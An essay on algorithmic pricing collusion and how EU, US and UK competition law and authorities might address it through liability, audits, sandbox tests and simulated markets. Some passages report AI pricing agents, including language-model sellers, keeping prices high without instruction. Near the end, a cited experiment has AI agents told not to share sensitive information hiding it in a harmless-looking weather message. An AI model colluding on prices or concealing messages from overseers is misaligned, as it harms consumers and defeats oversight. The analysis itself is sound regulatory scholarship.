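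Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took a firmer line in a speech in March 2017. She said businesses that use an automated system would be "held responsible for what it does", so they had better know how it works. Ezrachi and Stucke welcomed her call for accountability but thought the challenge was still to adapt the legislation. Being responsible for a high price doesn't make the price illegal. For example, a station owner on Martha's Vineyard who sets a high price by hand is responsible for it but has broken no law.

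### Sethi's case that American law already applies

Sethi denies that there is a gap in US law, arguing that courts tolerate tacit collusion only because intervening would do more harm than good. Parallel price rises don't prove coordination, since everyone's costs may have gone up. A court that did find coordination could only control prices or stop sellers from publishing them, and either would hurt buyers. Sethi argues that software removes both obstacles, because experts can inspect or test it and a court can order the firm to change it. Sethi therefore considers using a collusive program an avoidable act from which a court can infer a "tacit agreement", which Section 1 already prohibits. No one needs to have intended the result, since evidence of intent matters only as a guide to the likely effects, and the FTC wouldn't have to meet the *Ethyl* test.

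Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the FTC, suggested in 2017 that people replace the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". By that test, a program may watch and respond to rivals' prices if Bob may. Sethi's answer is that a court can't see what a manager was thinking but can examine a program. That answer works if courts tolerate Bob's conduct because they can't prove it or stop it, but not if they tolerate it because Bob acted alone, since examining the program doesn't affect that reason.

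The precedents don't settle the matter in Sethi's favour. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), an estate agent told competitors at a private dinner that he would raise his commission from 6 to 7 per cent, and said he didn't care what they did. Several followed, and the courts treated this as a conspiracy. But he was speaking to his competitors, whereas a pricing agent can rely on prices that sellers publish for their customers. By Sethi's account, the appeals court in the Cendyn case ruled in August 2025 that hotels subscribing to the same pricing service were engaged only in conscious parallelism, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. If sharing a program isn't an agreement, it is hard to see how using separate ones could be. Sethi argues for changing how courts apply Section 1, but they haven't accepted the argument so far.

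The proposed tests also have trouble telling collusion from competition. For a Predictable Agent, Sethi would have experts search the code for rules that tie the firm's price to a rival's, and gives a price of 0.998 times the rival's as an unambiguous example. But a seller with that rule undercuts its rival by 0.2 per cent, which is what a competitive seller might do. The example comes from two booksellers on Amazon, one of which priced a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's price, while the other charged 1.27059 times the first one's price. Each full round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by

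0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.27,

until the book cost more than $23 million. Neither rule would have caused this if the other seller had kept its price fixed, so an expert who read only one seller's code could not have predicted it.

For self-learning software, Sethi would run a copy in a simulation to see whether it has learned to reward high prices and punish low ones. Some software that keeps prices high would pass this test, because Lee's sellers rarely punished a rival for undercutting them, and the high prices that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied needed no threats.

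Sethi also believes that courts can ban the collusive features of a program without losing the useful ones. Ezrachi and Stucke are less confident. They warn that ordering software to ignore market prices could itself weaken competition. A seller that can't see its rivals' prices will find it harder to beat them.

### The European arguments

In *Policing Price Bots*, Blockx (2018) replied to Ezrachi and Stucke that the gap in EU law is smaller than they suggest. The EU courts look more at what firms communicate than at what they privately intend. A firm can take part in a concerted practice merely by receiving sensitive information from a competitor and failing to distance itself from it, even if nobody intended to restrict competition. Blockx concedes that a gap may remain when software collects prices that a rival has made public, though the European Commission hasn't ruled out that public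 communications could amount to a concerted practice. The concession is large because an Autonomous Machine would normally collect public prices.

Giacalone would hold firms responsible under Article 101 for a Predictable Agent but not for an Autonomous Machine. Giacalone prefers to treat pricing software as a tool that the firm controls. Some lawyers compare it instead to an employee, whose conduct counts as the firm's own, but Giacalone objects that an employee in EU law is a person who works under someone's direction for pay. If the tool signals a price rise and waits for rivals to respond, rivals who adjust their prices join a concerted practice unless they publicly distance themselves. That reasoning fits the airlines that filed future fares and waited for a reply. It applies less well to a shop that raises its actual prices, because the shop risks losing sales and its prices inform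 customers as well as rivals.

Giacalone argues that a firm doesn't direct the decisions of self-learning software, so the software isn't part of the firm and its conduct isn't the firm's. Giacalone also argues that there has been no meeting of minds, which Article 101 requires. This second argument follows the case law, but the first is harder to accept, since a firm could escape liability by giving its software more freedom, even though it chose the software, set the goal and kept the profit. The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter about human contractors, holding in *VM Remonts* (2016) that a firm can be liable for a contractor's part in collusion if the firm could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk.

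Another Italian scholar, Filippelli, would drop the meeting of minds as a requirement and treat it only as something that makes an infringement worse. Giacalone rejects this as contrary to the purpose of Article 101. Filippelli's proposal would close the gap, but it could also make human tacit collusion illegal.

Brambilla wants courts to interpret Article 101 in light of its purpose so that it covers self-learning software. Brambilla also considers three ways to make developers and deployers accountable. Strict product liability would make the developer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. Joint liability would make the developer and deployer both liable for the same infringement. Vicarious liability would make one party liable for another's acts, as employers are for those of their staff.

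Product liability fits this problem worst. A pricing agent that raises profits has done what its buyer wanted, so calling it defective is hard, and EU product liability law mainly compensates people for injury and damaged property. Joint liability makes more sense when the developer designed how the software learns and the deployer chose its goal. Vicarious liability faces Giacalone's objection that software is not a person, though legislators could make firms liable for it anyway. All three would still require courts to first accept the broader reading of Article 101, or legislators to change it.

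Some authorities can act without deciding who is at fault. Ezrachi and Stucke point to the UK, where the competition authority can investigate a whole market and order firms to change their behaviour or structure. This could bring prices down without a new definition of agreement or intent. But it would not compensate customers who had overpaid, and the firms would keep what they had already earned.

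## Auditing, sandbox tests and compliance by design

Ezrachi and Stucke ended their 2015 paper by suggesting checks and monitoring instead of new definitions of agreement and intent. They set out possible tools in their 2017 OECD note.

### Before or after prices rise

One option Ezrachi and Stucke considered was requiring firms in certain markets to report some kinds of pricing algorithm in advance. This would be costly for firms and authorities, and it would work worst for an Autonomous Machine, because a report filed before launch can describe the software's goal but not the strategy it will later learn.

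Alternatively, an authority could wait until prices in a market seem to move together, then open an inquiry and make the firms reveal how their algorithms work. This would involve fewer firms and do less to discourage new software. But buyers may have overpaid for years by then, and parallel prices don't prove collusion. Ezrachi and Stucke listed more advantages for this second approach without firmly choosing it. Under either approach, the authority still needs a way to find out what a pricing agent does.

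### Audits and sandbox tests

In an audit, the firm hands over its pricing agent and the authority judges whether the agent was designed to change how the market works. The authority could run a sandbox test, feeding the agent prices, costs and demand in a closed simulation and recording the prices it sets. Ezrachi and Stucke compare this to merger review, where an authority predicts whether a deal will weaken competition. But a pricing agent, unlike a one-time merger, can change every day.

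Their first objection is that the program the authority tests may not be the one setting prices. This can happen even if the firm doesn't cheat, because a self-learning agent keeps changing after the firm submits a copy. The deployer can also easily change the agent's goal, for example from maximising sales to maximising profit the day after it passes the test.

The authority also needs to know what prices would be under competition. Fish and colleagues knew the competitive price in their experiment because the simulated market had a known demand curve. An authority would have to estimate it, perhaps with no algorithm-free market for comparison. Ezrachi and Stucke add that there may be too many algorithms to check, that few officials have the expertise, and that firms will want to protect trade secrets.

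Ezrachi and Stucke's last objection is that auditing neural networks "may prove futile". A network's knowledge is spread across a huge number of connections, so an auditor can't find its strategy by reading the code. Their example is Libratus, a program that beat top poker players in 2017. Some of its moves looked like mistakes but turned out to be good, and it fixed its own weaknesses before the players could exploit them for long.

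Sandbox tests are more useful than that suggests, because an auditor can observe an agent's prices without understanding how it chose them. Lee learned a good deal about language-model sellers this way. The harder problem is deciding which rivals to put in the sandbox. In Lee's tests, Claude sellers kept profits high among themselves, but not in the market where each seller used a different model. An auditor could therefore pass or fail the same agent depending on its simulated competitors.

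### Compliance by design

Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that shifting the burden to firms could solve some of these problems. Firms would have to follow an industry code of practice for designing pricing agents, and inspectors would make random checks. The authority wouldn't have to examine every program, but somebody would have to write down what programs must not do.

Price-fixing is fairly easy to prevent by design because a cartel needs some contact between competitors, so a programmer can stop the software from messaging rivals or using their private data. Tacit collusion is harder to prevent because it requires only looking at public prices and setting one's own, which competitive sellers also do. A ban on following rivals' price rises would catch a shop that was only passing on a higher wholesale price. A ban on matching rivals' prices exactly would be easy to get around, since Lee's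 DeepSeek sellers stayed slightly below the Gemini sellers while prices remained high.

The rules are even harder to write for a program that learns. Ezrachi and Stucke point out that a self-learning program will look for "ingenious solutions", and many of the ways it might coordinate with rivals are legal. A firm could program its agent to obey competition law perfectly and still end up with cartel prices.

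Ezrachi and Stucke also considered making software ignore information that helps competitors but is of little use to customers. In one American case, oil companies publicly announced changes to the discounts they gave their franchised petrol stations. The stations had to buy from their own supplier regardless of what other suppliers offered, and drivers cared only about the price at the pump, so the announcements were useful mainly to rival oil companies. A code of practice could call for pricing agents to ignore such announcements. But an agent with enough other data might infer the missing figures, and Ezrachi and Stucke doubt that programmers could block whole data sets without making the software less efficient.

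### The collusion incubator

A collusion incubator simulates a whole market to find out what makes tacit collusion start or break down, whereas a sandbox test examines one firm's agent, usually to decide whether the firm may use it. Ezrachi and Stucke propose that an authority study the pricing algorithms in an industry and build its own versions, which would shadow the real ones until they responded in the same way. The authority would then change the conditions and see what happened to prices. It would use the results to choose a policy, so it wouldn't need to prove anything against a particular firm.

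One experiment would add a less patient seller, with similar software but a lower discount factor. With five equal sellers, the textbook threshold for keeping the monopoly price is 0.8, so a seller with heavy debts and a factor of 0.7 would undercut the others. If a more patient rival bought it, the threshold for the remaining four would fall to 0.75 and nobody would have a reason to undercut. An authority that saw this in the incubator would have grounds to oppose the merger. But the effect may be rare, because a seller whose rivals react quickly would have to be desperate for cash to value next week's profit so little.

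Other experiments would change what sellers can see. Ezrachi and Stucke imagine an app where a driver says they need petrol and nearby stations reply with private offers. The stations would never see each other's offers or learn where the driver went. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, language-model sellers charged less when the rival's price was hidden, which gives this idea some support. But private offers could also let a station charge each driver as much as that driver was willing to pay.

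Ezrachi and Stucke acknowledge that an incubator would be fairly static and would miss long-term changes in the market and the algorithms. Its copies may also be least reliable for the tests the authority most needs, such as how the software would respond to a new competitor or a new regulation. A copy that matches the real software in ordinary trading may respond differently to these changes, and the authority would have no past data to check it against.

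### Slowing down price changes

If fast reactions keep prices high, an authority could slow them down. Ezrachi and Stucke cite fuel rules in Austria and Western Australia that, by their account, limit stations' ability to match each other's prices more than once a day. A station that cuts its price then has time to win customers.

A one-day delay may be too short to make discounting profitable. In the earlier example of two sellers and a ten-day price war, discounting paid only if the rival took more than five days to react. With a one-day delay, it would pay only if the price war lasted less than two days.

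A limit on all price changes can also stop a station from cutting its price when it wants to. A government could avoid this by letting cuts take effect immediately and delaying only increases, but Ezrachi and Stucke explain how that could backfire. Suppose a small station discounts and a dominant competitor undercuts it at once. The small station has gained almost nothing, and the rule prevents it from going back to its old price. It may even have to cut further to keep its customers. The dominant firm would be stuck with a low price too, but it could probably afford that for longer. Software that could predict this would not discount, so a rule meant to help discounters would keep prices high.

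Bichler and colleagues' experiments give only limited support for slowing price changes, because reducing sellers' information had larger effects than making them update prices less often. An authority could use an incubator to compare the two kinds of delay before imposing either on real petrol stations.

### Harrington's proposal to ban certain algorithms

None of these tools makes tacit collusion illegal. Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed making it illegal for software in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019). He argues that courts punish communication because they can't see the strategy in a manager's head, whereas they can, at least in principle, see a program's strategy. Sethi later made a similar argument for applying Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Harrington thinks Section 1 doesn't fit, because software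 can't have the mutual understanding that an agreement requires. He would instead ban pricing algorithms with certain properties outright, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the ban under Section 5.

The relevant properties would be those that let a program reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. An investigator could look for them in the code, which Harrington calls static testing. This might work for Q-learning, because the investigator can read the pricing rule off the program's stored profit estimates. Where the code is too complex, the investigator would use dynamic testing, feeding the program chosen inputs and recording its prices. To see how it responds to rivals, the investigator could hold costs and demand fixed and change only the rivals' prices. The program may have changed since the period under suspicion, as Ezrachi and Stucke also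 warned, but Harrington thinks its response to rivals might be fairly stable.

He judges a possible ban by its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(banned | collusive) / P(banned | competitive).

One measure of a ban on collusive programs is the chance that it catches a collusive program divided by the chance that it catches a competitive one. A ban that caught 80 per cent of collusive programs and 10 per cent of competitive ones would have a ratio of 8. But if only 50 of 1,000 programs were collusive, the ban would catch 40 of them along with 95 competitive ones, so most of the firms it caught would have done nothing wrong. A narrower ban would catch fewer innocent firms but let more collusion continue.

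Harrington is hopeful that a good ban exists because the useful features of pricing software seem different from the collusive ones. Estimating demand doesn't require a program to influence its rivals, and personalized prices make collusion harder because competitors can't easily see them. But he also lists adjusting prices quickly as a useful feature, and Ezrachi and Stucke regard quick reactions as a main cause of the problem. A program that cuts its price as soon as a rival does may be competing for customers or punishing the rival, and that one response could look the same either way.

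Harrington accepts that nobody yet knows which properties to ban. Citing Ezrachi and Stucke's incubator, he proposes running learning algorithms in simulated markets and recording when prices rise above the competitive level. Researchers would look for properties that appear only in the high-price runs. They would then repeat the simulations with those properties banned, to see whether the ban made high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones. If this worked, compliance by design would become more practical, because a firm could program its software to test itself regularly for the banned property.

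Like Sethi's simulation test, a ban on rewards and punishments would miss high prices that last without threats. The coin-tossing seller never reacts to its rival but still fails the stricter standard in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, which suggests testing for something other than rewards and punishments.

### What authorities have done

Authorities have so far mostly published studies and advice. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025) suggests that they may need to look at how a firm designed and supervised its software, and whether it could reasonably have predicted or prevented the collusion, instead of relying only on evidence of intent. The report also discusses a right for authorities to audit AI systems after the event, and a duty on firms to disclose documents about their models and training data. Some scholars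 see these as an alternative to new prohibitions. An audit right would help an authority investigate, but it wouldn't make tacit collusion unlawful.

The OECD expects agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act over long periods with little supervision, to make all this harder. Such systems keep adapting, so an audit can quickly go out of date. In its November 2025 report, the OECD still called tacit collusion by self-learning AI hypothetical. That was a reasonable description of enforcement, but Fish and colleagues had already produced high prices with language models in simulations.

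In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave firms more practical advice in *AI and collusion*. The CMA sets out versions of Ezrachi and Stucke's four categories and tells firms they may need to audit their pricing software and the data it uses. For language models, it suggests testing differently worded prompts and adding explicit instructions not to collude. Testing prompts makes sense because Fish and colleagues got different prices from two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion.

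The instructions are less certain to work. A language model can interpret a loosely worded order to compete, which older software could not, but the firm will also tell it to make money. The CMA itself cites an experiment in which AI agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. The CMA's advice is also voluntary, whereas Ezrachi and Stucke had imagined a code that firms must follow.

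The CMA says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion and has the expertise to investigate pricing systems, but it doesn't report running a firm's pricing agent in a simulation. An earlier CMA study, which the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) summarises, listed ways to run such simulations with a firm's cooperation. It also listed ways to study an algorithm from outside, such as collecting its prices automatically or recruiting consumers as mystery shoppers.

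No competition authority appears to have publicly reported a sandbox test for tacit collusion or built a collusion incubator. The nearest example in the OECD's account comes from Italy, where the authority fed "laboratory" inputs to the algorithm that chooses which seller's offer Amazon features most prominently. The authority found that the algorithm favoured sellers who used Amazon's logistics service. The case was about Amazon favouring itself, not about sellers colluding. Because the authority had no access to the algorithm's internal systems, the test may not have captured how the algorithm worked overall or how it would behave after further learning.

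More tests may follow, as *The reality gap*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, reports that authorities in several areas of law increasingly ask firms for access to testing environments. It also questions how closely any simulation can match a live market. Current competition cases may not need a testing environment. According to Conventus Law, two days before publishing its advice, the CMA announced an investigation into whether three hotel chains had shared sensitive information through a data analytics company. That is a Hub and Spoke case, which the CMA can pursue by tracing who gave what data to whom.
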